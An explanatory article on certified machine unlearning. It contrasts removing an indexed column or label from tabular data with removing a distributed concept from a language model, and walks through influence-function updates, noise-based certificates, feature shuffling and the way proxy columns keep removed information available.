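# Unlearning a table column and unlearning a concept in text: what certified guarantees cover

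## What a certificate of unlearning compares

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model. Much of the early work responded to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers have since applied the idea to leaked credit card numbers, copyrighted novels and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The simplest method is to correct the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this is very expensive for a large model, and sometimes the original data no longer exist. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model, which leaves the problem of showing that the adjustment worked.

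Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the adjusted model is statistically close, within stated limits, to one retrained on corrected data. The correction is easy to write down for a table of patients, but not for a topic that a language model has learned from thousands of differently worded texts. Most of the difficulty in extending such guarantees to text stems from this.

### Rows, columns and labels

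Suppose a hospital trains a model on a table like this one (the patients are invented):

| Patient | Age | Smoker | Chronic cough | Lung disease ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 58 | no | no | no |
| 3 | 47 | yes | no | no |

Each row is one training example. Age, smoker and chronic cough are the features, the facts the model uses to make predictions. The final column is the label, the answer the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to minimize the error in its predictions on these rows.

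Now the hospital decides that the model should never have used smoking status. The correction is to overwrite every cell in the "smoker" column with the same neutral value, and anyone can list those cells by row and column. A target is indexed when every occurrence has a known position, as with this column or a single wrong diagnosis in the label column.

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* that language models fit the same scheme. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, so the preceding tokens are the features and the next token is the label. If every word counts as one token, the sentence "Smoking damages the lungs" gives three examples: "Smoking" with the label "damages", "Smoking damages" with the label "the", and "Smoking damages the" with the label "lungs".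 The word "damages" is a label in the first example and a feature in the other two. A correction to text therefore has to change labels as well as features.

In text, the counterpart to the hospital example is a language model that has to forget that smoking damages the lungs. Every copy of the sentence "Smoking damages the lungs" is still an indexed target, since a search will find it. The fact itself is a distributed concept, because the model could have learned it from medical papers, cigarette packets, novels and obituaries, in any wording, and no list of positions in the training text covers it.

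### The inequality

D is the original training data, D′ the corrected dataset, A the training procedure and U the unlearning method. Training from scratch on D′ gives the retrained reference, A(D′). Two runs on the same data give slightly different models because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A proof therefore compares how likely retraining and unlearning are to produce models of any given kind, rather than comparing two individual models.

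Warnecke and colleagues adapt their definition from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models and for all D and D′, both of these lines hold:

> P[U(A(D), D, D′) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ T] + δ
>
> P[A(D′) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[U(A(D), D, D′) ∈ T] + δ

Let T be the set of all models with a given property. For any such property, the upper line means that unlearning is at most slightly more likely than retraining to produce a model in T, and the lower line means that it is at most slightly less likely. ε sets the permitted ratio, and δ is a small extra allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as a bound on the probability that the ratio limit fails. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so that e^ε is about 1.105. If 10 per cent of retraining runs produce a model with the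 property, then between about 8.1 and 12.1 per cent of unlearning runs must do so. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical, which can be achieved trivially by discarding the old model and retraining.

Guo and colleagues wrote the definition for deleting a training example. Warnecke and colleagues let D′ be any corrected version of the data, so it can also be a version with a blanked column or a changed label.

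The inequality is demanding because it must hold for every set T. In a toy dataset from Guo and colleagues, each example has a feature that no other example uses, so a model trained without that example gives the feature a weight of exactly zero. Suppose an unlearning method shrinks the weight to 0.001. The adjusted model is numerically almost the same as the reference, but anyone who sees a nonzero weight can tell that the example was once in the training data. Let T be the set of models that give this feature a nonzero weight. Retraining never produces a model in T and this unlearning method always does, so no value of ε satisfies the inequality. Certified methods therefore add enough random noise during training to hide whatever trace the update leaves.

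A certificate thus specifies a target, a corrected dataset and a measure of distance between models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for work that specifies all three, but they allow the choice of distance to vary. The survey by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Machine Unlearning*, distinguishes three standards. Exact unlearning requires the weights to have the same distribution as after retraining, strong unlearning requires the two distributions only to be close, and weak unlearning requires only the final activations (roughly, the model's outputs) to match. Weak unlearning is the easiest to achieve, but it does not establish what remains in the weights.

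The target has to come from outside the mathematics. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a study of outdated programming knowledge in language models, points out that every unlearning method depends on someone first identifying the knowledge and representing it as data to forget. The inequality does not check that step. If the hospital blanks "smoker" but overlooks another column called "cigarettes per day", the certificate is still valid but applies to the wrong D′.

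### One patient more or less

Certified unlearning takes its inequality from differential privacy. A training procedure A is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. The inequality is the same, but it compares A(D) with A(D′), where D and D′ are datasets that differ in a single record. That record is the unit of guarantee, the piece of data whose change the bound covers.

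Guo and colleagues note that a differentially private procedure already meets their definition for one record without an unlearning step, because the model hardly depended on that record. The reverse does not hold, because a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and looks up the closest one, is not differentially private, yet deleting an example from its store removes it completely.

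*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains the idea with a parable about smoking, which also shows the idea's limit for unlearning a concept. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. They go up whether or not her record was in the study. Differential privacy protects Mary from the effects of taking part but leaves the finding intact, which is right for medical research because the purpose is to produce such findings. Someone who wants a language model to forget that smoking damages the lungs wants the finding removed and has no particular interest in Mary's record.

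### What the reference has already learned

The same thing happens with documents. If we delete one article about smoking from a large collection and retrain, the new model will almost certainly still answer "yes" when asked whether smoking damages the lungs. If it does so in 99 per cent of runs, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower line of the inequality means that the unlearned model must answer "yes" in at least 88 per cent of runs. A certificate with so narrow a target therefore guarantees that most of the knowledge stays. The guarantee depends on the reference, so if the reference lacked the fact and answered "yes" in only 1 per cent of runs, the unlearned model could do so in at most about 2.1 per cent.

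Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that, under the standard definition, unlearning removes only the knowledge added by training on the forget set, the examples chosen for deletion. A model that never saw those examples may still get them right by generalising from others. In their illustration, the forget set holds two circles and a star. The remaining data has many circles but few stars, so a model retrained without the forget set still classifies the circles correctly but gets the star wrong. They call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the broader goal of matching a model trained without any example of the concept.

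Formally, this is the same comparison with a much larger deletion. They concede that specifying the full set of examples may be impossible in practice. For very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set to specify.

Yoon and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They consider a request to forget a fact, a person or a dangerous skill a matter of policy, because someone must choose how far it reaches, and they think it should go by another name. For example, if the target is "Paris is the capital of France", someone must decide whether the model should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. The disagreement is partly about words. In the smoking example, both positions face the same practical obstacle, since somebody has to decide which texts belong to the concept before there is a D′ to prove anything about.

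### Observed and latent information

There is a wider gap between what a dataset contains and what a model can derive from it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes observed information, which is in the training data, from latent information, which is not in the training data but can be derived from patterns the model learned. If Carlos goes to Susan's house on Thursday in one training text and Susan lives in Philadelphia in another, then Carlos's being in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent information. Whole concepts, such as gravity or Spiderman, are complicated mixtures of both, and the paper describes the line between latent information and a concept as somewhat arbitrary.

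The "smoker" column contains only observed information. The fact that smoking damages the lungs is observed in texts that state it, and may be latent in many texts that do not.

Bogen and colleagues also distinguish two aims, removal and suppression. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of the model. It works on observed information, because people can edit a dataset before training much as they edit a database, but it does not stop the model from generating something that resembles the deleted data. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, through further training, direct edits to the model or a filter on its replies. It can reach latent information, at least in part, but it leaves the data's influence in the weights and does not guarantee that the model can never produce the content.

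*Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes the two requests informally. One person wants the model to behave as though it had never trained on certain texts, and another wants it to produce nothing related to Harry Potter. Certified unlearning, as defined above, addresses the first request.

### Four readings of "the concept is gone"

Concept-level absence, where a model lacks a concept rather than certain training examples, can mean at least four things.

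1. Influence: no text about the concept had any effect on the model.
2. Prompting: no prompt brings the concept out.
3. Activations: nobody can read the concept from the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text.
4. Relearning: teaching the model the concept takes as much data or training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

A model can pass a test of whether deleted data still influences it, yet fail a test of whether prompts can elicit the deleted information. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without any of one person's data. Because the model has still learned from data about similar people, it reveals the person's state of health when a user's prompt supplies an address and some demographic details. In a simpler case, a model that has seen many other phone numbers may still generate a particular number after every text containing it has been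 deleted.

Passing on prompting and failing on activations is what one would expect from refusal training. Imagine a model so thoroughly trained to say "I don't know" about smoking and lungs that no wording gets past it. To refuse at the right moments it must still tell such questions apart from others, so something inside it tracks the topic. That alone does not prove that the fact is still there. But Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which inspection of internal representations revealed information that researchers had assumed forgotten. (Real refusals are also much leakier than the imagined one: paraphrases or a change of language are often enough.)

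A model's activations can show no trace of a concept that the model would still relearn quickly. Suppose an unlearning method garbles the word "smoking" in the model's early layers but leaves intact the later weights that link smoking to lungs. Someone inspecting the later activations would find nothing about lungs, yet a little further training would undo the garbling and restore the link, far sooner than a model without those weights could learn the fact. The case is not purely hypothetical, since there are reports, also cited by Yoon and colleagues, that light additional training brings back supposedly forgotten material. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for context-sensitive unlearning, treats unlearning as only a candidate remedy because current methods may merely obscure knowledge. Even for activations, Triantafillou and colleagues note, methods for erasing a concept may guarantee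 its removal only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers, and a more flexible predictor might still find it.

A model can also fail on influence alone. Texts about smoking teach a model not only that smoking is harmful, but also what bronchitis is and how doctors report a trial. A model that had completely lost the fact about harm but kept the rest would pass tests based on prompting, activations and relearning, even though the texts had clearly influenced it. Yoon and colleagues accept that unlearning in their strict sense must also remove any skill that came from the deleted data, to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. Someone who wanted only the fact removed would find this excessive. *ConceptGuard* raises a similar objection to filtering concepts with both harmful and benign uses out of the training data, since the benign uses would disappear too.

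Of the four readings, a certificate directly covers only influence, and only for the data that D′ leaves out or overwrites. It covers the other three only by comparison with the reference, the retrained model. If the distance concerns the weights, then "answers this prompt", "reveals the concept to this probe" and "relearns the concept within a hundred steps" can each define a set T, and the certified model must have each property about as often as the retrained one. If the distance concerns only outputs, the comparison covers prompting but not probing or relearning.

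## How a column or a label is unlearned with a guarantee

Warnecke and colleagues prove a guarantee about the weights of a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer from a table. Their method estimates in one step what the weights would have been if the data had been correct from the start. The estimate is slightly wrong, and random noise in the original training hides the error. The step comes from influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that measures how much an estimate depends on a single data point.

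### The two lists

The hospital first makes two lists. Z contains the training examples that need correcting, in the form the model trained on, and Z̃ contains their corrected versions. These examples are the only difference between D and D′.

Warnecke and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correction. Replacing a feature overwrites chosen cells, and the new value can vary from row to row, for example when random digits replace each leaked credit card number. Replacing a label changes a patient's diagnosis and keeps the patient's features. Revoking a feature removes a column from the model. If the "smoker" column stores "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, then Z, the set of records to change, contains only patients 1 and 3 for a revocation, because patient 2 already has a zero in that column.

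Revocation, unlike the other two, removes an input from the model, so adjusting the old model's weights cannot turn it into a model trained without the column. Suppose, however, that the model computes a score of the form w₁·age + w₂·smoker + w₃·cough. If every patient has a zero under "smoker", the middle term is zero whatever the value of w₂, and the model predicts exactly what it would have without the column. A lemma in the paper states that if inputs enter a model only through weighted sums, training on a zeroed column is equivalent to training without the column. This condition covers logistic regression and several kinds of neural network. The hospital can therefore set the column to zero, update the weights and then remove the input. The value must be zero because a column of ones would add w₂ to every patient's score.

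### Two ways of moving the weights

Training looks for the weights θ that minimize this loss:

> L(θ; D) = Σ ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + bᵀθ

The first term adds up the model's errors over all examples z. The second penalizes large weights, with a strength λ that the hospital chooses. The third contains a vector b, which is zero in ordinary training and random when the certificate requires noise.

To exchange an example for its corrected version, one subtracts the old error from the sum and adds the new one. Minimizing the new sum from scratch would be retraining. The shortcut is to look only at gradients. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) gives the direction in which the error on z rises fastest as the weights change. Let G be the sum of the gradients for the corrected examples minus the sum for the originals, all taken at the old weights. Warnecke and colleagues then offer two updates:

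> First-order: θ_new = θ − τ·G
>
> Second-order: θ_new = θ − H⁻¹·G

The first-order and second-order updates both move the weights towards the corrected examples and away from the originals, whereas ordinary further training on the corrected examples would only move them towards the corrected ones. In the first-order update, someone has to choose the step size τ and check separately that it was large enough. The second-order update determines the step length from the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

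A model with one weight is enough to show the difference. Suppose it predicts the same number θ for each of the three patients, where 1 means lung disease and 0 means none. The error on a patient is half the squared difference between θ and the label, and λ = 1. The labels in the hospital's table are 1, 0 and 0, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0.25. The hospital then discovers that patient 3 did develop lung disease. Retraining on 1, 0 and 1 would give θ = 0.5. At the old weight, patient 3's gradient is 0.25 with the wrong label and −0.75 with the right one, so G = −1. The Hessian is 4, so the second-order update adds 1/4 to the weight and gives exactly 0.5, the same as retraining. The first-order update with τ = 0.1 moves the weight only to 0.35.

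The second-order update is exact in this example because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes with the weights, so the update only approximates the retrained model.

The Hessian also requires a lot of memory and computation. A model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with p³. For about 2,000 weights, the whole update takes less than a second. For a network with 1.8 million weights, the matrix would have over three trillion entries and need roughly 13 terabytes of storage at four bytes per entry. Warnecke and colleagues approximate the inverse for such networks without storing the matrix, and they acknowledge that this weakens the theoretical guarantee.

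### From a small residual to a certificate

In their proof, Warnecke and colleagues use the gradient residual to measure how far the updated model is from the retrained reference without computing the reference. The gradient residual is the gradient of the whole loss on the corrected data at the updated weights. The residual is zero at the retrained weights because they minimize that loss.

The residual measures distance to the retrained model only if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and sides that keep getting steeper. The residual is then zero only at the retrained model, and elsewhere the distance is at most the residual's size divided by λ. In the example, the residual has size 1 at the old weight of 0.25, 0.6 at the first-order result of 0.35, and 0 at the retrained weight of 0.5.

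The noise vector b makes it possible to certify an update that is only close to the retrained model. With noise b in the loss, retraining on the corrected labels gives the weight (2 − b)/4. The first-order result of 0.35 is therefore wrong if b = 0, but it is exactly what retraining would have given if b had been 0.6. If b varies from run to run over a range much wider than 0.6, someone who sees the weight 0.35 cannot tell whether it came from the first-order update with b = 0 or from retraining with b = 0.6. Warnecke and colleagues take the general form of this argument from Guo and colleagues. An updated model with residual r is the exact retrained model for a noise vector that differs from the actual one by r. If the residual is never larger than some bound β, the noise distribution only has to make vectors within β of each other almost equally likely.

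Gaussian noise does this when its scale σ satisfies

> σ = β·c/ε, with c = √(2·ln(1.5/δ))

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, c is about 3.16, so the noise scale is about 31.6 times the residual bound. Cutting δ to a tenth of its value raises the noise scale by about a fifth, while doing the same to ε raises it tenfold.

Whether a model remains useful with this much noise depends on how much data it has. For a residual of 0.6, the formula gives a noise scale of about 19. With three patients, noise of that size moves the weight by nearly 5, which makes the model useless. With 50,000 patients, the same noise would move the weight by only about 0.0004, because the loss rises much more steeply around its minimum when there is more data.

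The noise has to be in the loss when the model first trains. A hospital that trained without it cannot get this certificate from a later update, however accurate the update is. The hospital also has to choose β before training, when it does not yet know what it will be asked to remove. After an update, it can compute the actual residual in one pass through the corrected data. If the residual exceeds β, the certificate does not hold and the hospital has to retrain.

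### How the bound grows

For the second-order update, Warnecke and colleagues give this bound on the residual:

> ‖∇L(θ_new; D′)‖ ≤ (γ_z²·γ″/λ²)·M²·|Z|²

|Z| is the number of affected examples. M adds up the largest change to each affected feature, after scaling every row to a length of at most 1. γ_z limits how fast an example's gradient can change when the example changes, and γ″ limits how fast the curvature can change when the weights do.

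The bound grows with the square of |Z|, so ten times as many affected rows make it a hundred times larger. Correcting 500 patients' records therefore requires a hundred times as much noise as correcting 50, for the same ε and δ. The hospital could instead keep the noise the same and let ε rise from 0.1 to 10, but the guarantee would then allow probabilities to differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would make it of very little use.

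By a lemma in the same proof, the old model, without any update, has a residual of at most γ_z·M·|Z| on the corrected data. The second-order bound is lower than this only while γ_z·γ″·M·|Z| is less than λ². Beyond that number of rows, the theorem gives a worse bound for the updated model than for the old one. The bound for the first-order update is (1 + τγn)·γ_z·M·|Z|, where n is the number of training examples and γ limits how fast an example's gradient changes with the weights. This is never below the old model's bound, whatever the value of τ, so only experiments support the first-order update.

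Splitting a large correction into batches slows the growth of the residual bound. After T updates, the residual is at most T times the bound for a single update. The bound for a batch of 50 rows is a hundredth of the bound for 500 rows, so the total for ten such batches is a tenth of the bound for correcting all 500 at once. When Warnecke and colleagues unlearned 100 features in ten steps, the residual fell sharply, especially on the two smaller tables they tested, but accuracy hardly improved. The second-order update took ten times as long because it needs a new Hessian at each step. The bounds also add up when requests arrive one after another, so each request uses up part of a fixed noise budget.

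The theorem has two weaknesses. First, it covers only changed features. A changed label also changes an example's gradient, so the argument should carry over with a term for the size of the label change, but the printed bound has no such term. Second, one line of the appendix proof contains an extra factor of |Z| that the next line drops. If the factor belongs there, the bound grows cubically, so ten times as many rows make it a thousand times larger. But the factor comes from a sum over all rows of D′, so it should arguably be n. The growth would then stay quadratic, but the bound would be n times larger than the theorem states. Neither weakness affects the step from residual to certificate, which works with any valid β.

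### Four tables

Warnecke and colleagues tested the certified version on logistic regression models for four datasets, using 80 per cent of each for training.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 33,716 | 4,902 | remove words that are personal names |
| Android malware | 49,226 | 2,081 | remove web addresses found in the apps |
| Census income | 48,842 | 81 | set marital status, sex and race to zero for randomly chosen people |
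| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | set age, body mass index and sex to zero for some individuals |

The spam and malware tests are closer to the hospital's request because they remove entire columns. The other two tests change only selected cells, so they affect far fewer rows.

The results are averages over 100 random combinations of features for each dataset. On the spam, malware and diabetes data, the second-order update left a residual about ten times smaller than any other method, including another round of training on the corrected data. With the noise set for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, its accuracy stayed close to that of retraining for up to about 60 changed features, while most of the alternatives lost accuracy at 20 or fewer.

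As the number of changed features rose, accuracy fell moderately on the census and diabetes data and steeply on the spam and malware data. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to the amount of noise required for certified removal of whole columns. The number of weights probably also contributes, since the noise affects every weight. The typical length of a Gaussian noise vector is σ times the square root of the number of weights, or about 70σ for the spam model and 9σ for the census model.

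A second experiment confirms that the noise, not the updates, reduces accuracy. Without noise, and so without a certificate, removing or replacing 120 features lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on all four datasets. In the same experiment, a small neural network was more accurate than logistic regression by less than five points on one dataset and by less than one on the other three. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that for data like these, anyone who needs a guarantee should prefer the simpler model.

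A certificate requires a β that no permitted request can exceed. The tests estimated β from 100 sampled combinations of features, so a combination that wasn't sampled could exceed it. The accuracy figures therefore show roughly how much a certificate reduces accuracy, but the tested models had no proven bound for every request.

The time saved is also modest where the guarantee applies. Retraining the malware model took 6.82 seconds, and the second-order update took 0.63. On the spam data, the update took 5.42 seconds and retraining took only 1.52, because of the Hessian. A company that no longer has the full original data can use the second-order update only if someone computed and stored the Hessian in advance, and reusing an old Hessian makes the update less accurate.

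### Wrong labels and neural networks

A neural network's loss has many low points, and the gradient is zero at each of them. A small residual therefore shows only that the model is near one of these points, which may not be the one that retraining would reach. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) distinguishes models by size. A model too small to fit all of its training data has a unique best set of weights, so exact unlearning has an obvious definition, but a network large enough to fit every example usually has many sets of weights that do so equally well.

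Warnecke and colleagues tried their updates on a network with 1.8 million weights, which sorts the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They swapped some of the labels between pairs of classes, labelling some cats as trucks and some trucks as cats. Accuracy was 87 per cent on clean data and dropped by about 10 per cent on average after the swaps. They then used each method to correct the labels in batches of 512 images, changing only the final layers of the network.

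No method undid the damage completely. With 2,500 flipped labels, the first-order and second-order updates both came close to the original accuracy, as did training a little longer on the corrected labels. With 10,000, none of the three methods restored it adequately. The first-order update took about 10 seconds and the second-order update 20.8, against more than 15 minutes for retraining. In another test with 5,000 flipped labels, accuracy after unlearning stayed roughly the same for networks of up to 42 million weights.

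This experiment has no certificate, and its measure of success is accuracy on new images. That measure is sensible for a company that wants its classifier to work again, but it does not show that the weights are free of traces of the wrong labels. Traces very likely remain, because the earlier layers also learned from those labels and the updates did not change those layers.

Sharding is an alternative that needs no assumption about the loss. It splits the data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each, and the models vote on every prediction. To correct an example, one retrains only the model whose shard contains it, and the result is the same as if the example had been correct all along. But Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, 150 changed examples have about a 99 per cent chance of reaching every shard. This probability depends only on the number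 of shards and the number of changed examples, so a larger dataset does not help. A "smoker" column with more than a few hundred smokers reaches every shard, and the hospital has to retrain everything. Voting also reduces accuracy. Sharding was the least accurate method on the high-dimensional spam and malware data and in the image test, although the number of flipped labels did not affect its accuracy in the image test.

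Warnecke and colleagues wrote that guarantees like theirs were out of reach for neural networks. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues have since shown in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that certificates for networks are possible with a different method. They continue training on the remaining data while adding noise. The noise gradually makes models from different starting points harder to tell apart, until the unlearned model is close in distribution to one that never saw the deleted examples. Their certificate covers deleting whole training examples, which differs from blanking a column because blanking keeps the affected patients in the data.

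Small corrections to the training data can also have large effects on a network. In the strongly convex case, changing a few examples moves the best weights only a little, and the influence-function step relies on this. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) constructs a small counterexample for other models. Its data contain a simple shortcut that helps predict the label and a more complicated feature, the product of two inputs, that matches the label on the retained examples but contradicts it on a small group to be forgotten. After retraining without that group, the shortcut becomes negligible and the model relies on the product, which the original model had never learned. Unlearning that starts from the original model can miss this feature, however long it runs. To match the retrained model, an unlearning method may therefore have to add a new feature as well as remove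 an old one.

### Shuffling a column

Yang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Feature Unlearning*, propose a way to remove a column from a neural network without using a Hessian. The hospital randomly shuffles the values in the "smoker" column among the patients, so patient 1 might get patient 2's "no". It then trains the existing network a little further on the shuffled table, with the original loss.

Yang and colleagues prove that shuffling the column makes it independent of both the label and the remaining features, so the mutual information between them (how much one reveals about the other) falls to zero. They also prove that the remaining features' Shapley values (the share of a prediction credited to each feature) are almost surely the same in the unlearned network as in a retrained one. They describe the assumptions behind the guarantee as mild.

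The independence comes from the random shuffle, but any single shuffle leaves some correlation by chance. In the three-patient table, a third of all shuffles produce the original column. In a table with 50,000 rows, the leftover correlation is typically below half a per cent, which hardly matters.

The shuffled column carries no information in D′, but the network may still retain some from its original training. It matches its reference only if the additional training takes it to where training on the shuffled table from the start would have led. *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning* analyses a related case in linear regression, where a model trains further on the data that remain after a deletion. The model can reach zero loss on those data and still fail to forget, because the influence of the original training persists. Shuffling should do better, since a network that still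 relies on "smoker" now makes mistakes and its weights have to change. Even so, a low loss on the shuffled table does not show that every trace of the original column is gone.

Equal Shapley values are also not equivalent to an (ε, δ) certificate, because they cover only how the remaining features contribute to predictions. A hospital worried that smoking status sways its predictions may find them more useful than a certificate, though other columns can still indicate who smokes. A patient who wants proof that the weights reveal nothing about the deleted column would need the certificate.

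Yang and colleagues tested the method on six public tables and three types of network, removing the most important or second most important feature. The unlearned networks were nearly as accurate as retrained ones and made almost no use of the removed feature, and unlearning took about a tenth of the time of retraining. To check whether the unlearned model could be distinguished from a retrained one, they used a membership inference attack, which did no better than guessing. They also tested the method on a network that predicts gender from photographs of celebrities, shuffling noses and eyes between the photographs. After 20 passes through the data, the network's accuracy was on average 97.31 per cent of the retrained network's, and after 100 passes it was 99.12 per cent.

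### What has to be in place first

All of this requires someone to first write down Z, the complete list of affected examples, which takes one line of code for a column.

The hospital must also be able to specify Z̃, which is harder for labels than for features. A feature can be set to zero, but a diagnosis has no neutral value. To correct a wrong diagnosis, the hospital must know what the patient had; otherwise it can only delete the row. Even a feature may have several reasonable replacements, each of which defines a different D′ and a different retrained reference.

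The influence-function certificate also requires a strongly convex loss whose gradients change at a limited rate. Warnecke and colleagues say that other models need a separate measure of success. They used accuracy for the flipped labels, and they measured how easily someone could extract a telephone number that a small text model had memorized. Such measures are often available because the problem was usually discovered through one of them, but they test only for the leak that someone already knows about.

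The correction also has to be small. The researchers report that the method works well for hundreds of features and thousands of labels, but not for changes to millions of data points. They also argue that some limit must exist. If the update worked for corrections of any size, one could take any trained model, exchange its entire dataset for another, and obtain a model of the new data in a single step. The update could then replace every learning algorithm, which they regard as impossible.

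The main limitation for text is that someone must first find the content to remove. Warnecke and colleagues call this detection a hard problem and leave it to others. The method depends on the data, the model and the use. For instance, existing techniques for finding memorized sequences in text models do not transfer easily to images.

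## Why removing a column need not remove the information

A certificate for the "smoker" column covers only the cells in that column. The hospital may have wanted more, because smoking also affects the values in other columns. "Feature unlearning" can mean unlearning the carrier, which is the column that records smoking status, or the attribute, which is each patient's smoking status itself.

*Benchmarking Federated Machine Unlearning methods for Tabular Data* (2025) defines forgetting a feature as setting its values to zero. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, instead require that nobody can infer anything about the feature from the model's outputs beyond what they already knew. A model can fully meet the first definition and still fall far short of the second.

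### Tobacco spending

Suppose the hospital's table also records how much each patient spends on tobacco. Let s be smoking status and p be tobacco spending, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the outcome equal s, so that every smoker develops lung disease and nobody else does. The model predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of s and p. We fit the weights by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error.

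With both columns available, the weights are 1 and 0, since spending adds nothing once smoking status is known. The hospital then sets s to zero for everyone and retrains. Only one useful column remains, and its least-squares weight is the correlation:

> Before: prediction = 1·s + 0·p
>
> After: prediction = 0.9·p

The new predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with s, so they explain 0.9², or 81 per cent, of its variance. If half the patients smoke, and spending follows a bell curve of the same width among smokers and non-smokers, guessing "smoker" whenever the prediction is above average will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

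The certificate nevertheless holds with ε and δ both zero, because the hospital's model is the retrained reference.

A cruder method would delete the weight on s and leave the weight on p at zero. The resulting model predicts the average for everyone and reveals nothing about who smokes, but it fails the certificate for every ε and every δ below 1, because retraining always gives spending a weight of 0.9. A certified method must therefore add the proxy to a model that did not use it, so deleting a column can require a new feature, just as deleting examples does in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*. The shuffling method of Yang and colleagues would also give spending a weight of 0.9, since it leaves that column intact.

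Deleting the spending column as well would solve the problem in this example, but many tables have no single obvious proxy. Suppose ten columns each have a correlation of 0.5 with smoking and are related to one another only through smoking. Each column explains 25 per cent of the variance of s, and together they explain 77 per cent.

### Leaving out a protected attribute

Fairness research ran into this problem early, because leaving out the column for sex or race is the obvious way to stop a model from discriminating by it. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and four colleagues call this "fairness through blindness" and explain that it fails when a decision-maker replaces the explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. They call this a redundant encoding. Its best-known form is redlining, where a bank refuses loans by neighbourhood. The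 substitution can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. They also warn that when months or years of someone's online activity are available, information about group membership may be spread across the whole history.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the same reason for calling the approach ineffective and notes that a single feature, such as the name on a CV, can reveal gender. Xu and Strohmer cite a recruitment tool that Amazon built in 2014 and eventually abandoned. It had learned mostly from men's applications and marked down words associated with women. Removing explicit references to gender did not help, because other details, such as having attended an all-female college, still indicated it.

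### Influence through other columns

Common checks on a model can miss a proxy for a removed column. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) retrained a heart-disease model without its smoking column, using partly synthetic data whose causal structure they knew. Two standard measures of feature importance, one based on Shapley values and the other on how much predictions worsen when a column is shuffled, suggested that smoking no longer had any noticeable influence. A test that followed the effects of smoking into other columns found substantial influence through blood pressure and body mass index. Mazhar and Galhotra present this as a proof of concept.

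In *CAFÉ* (2025), the same two researchers turn the test into a definition. A model has forgotten a feature if changing it, together with everything it causes, does not change the prediction. They measure what is left by

> I(M) = average over patients of |M(x₁) − M(x₀)|

where x₀ and x₁ describe the same patient with two different values of the feature, and with the columns that depend on it recalculated. If smoking causes the tobacco spending, then raising s by one unit raises p by 0.9 and the retrained model's prediction by 0.81. The original model's prediction would have risen by 1, so 81 per cent of the influence is still there. A check that changes s and holds p fixed would report zero.

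Mazhar and Galhotra tried their test on two benchmark causal networks with four unlearning methods. The test correctly identified which of two models retained more of the feature's influence 92 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with at most 71 per cent for existing checks. Someone must specify which columns the feature affects, although a rough ordering was enough on census data.

This definition is stricter than deleting the column but more lenient than requiring that nobody can infer the attribute. A parent's smoking may predict a patient's own smoking without being caused by it. *CAFÉ* therefore allows the model to keep using the parent's smoking. The model may also retain information about the deleted feature, provided that the information does not causally affect its predictions.

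### Independence as a guarantee

Xu and Strohmer require the predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, so they must have the same distribution among smokers as among non-smokers. Equivalently, the mutual information between prediction and attribute, I(Ŷ; Z), must be zero. Since exact independence is often impractical, they allow a small tolerance. A second tolerance limits the loss of accuracy, because otherwise a model that predicts the same number for everyone would qualify.

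A standard inequality converts the first tolerance into a limit on how accurately anyone can guess. If half the patients smoke, whether a patient smokes is one bit of information. If the predictions carry at most 0.1 bit about smoking, guesses based on them can be at most about 68 per cent accurate. At 0.01 bit, the limit is about 56 per cent. The retrained model in the tobacco example leaks about 0.92 bit.

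No later processing of the predictions can increase the leak. But the protection is weaker for rare values. Xu and Strohmer bound how far the predictions for one group can differ from those for everyone, and this bound grows with one over the square root of the group's share. If one patient in a hundred has an attribute, the bound for that group is ten times looser than their bound on the average difference across groups.

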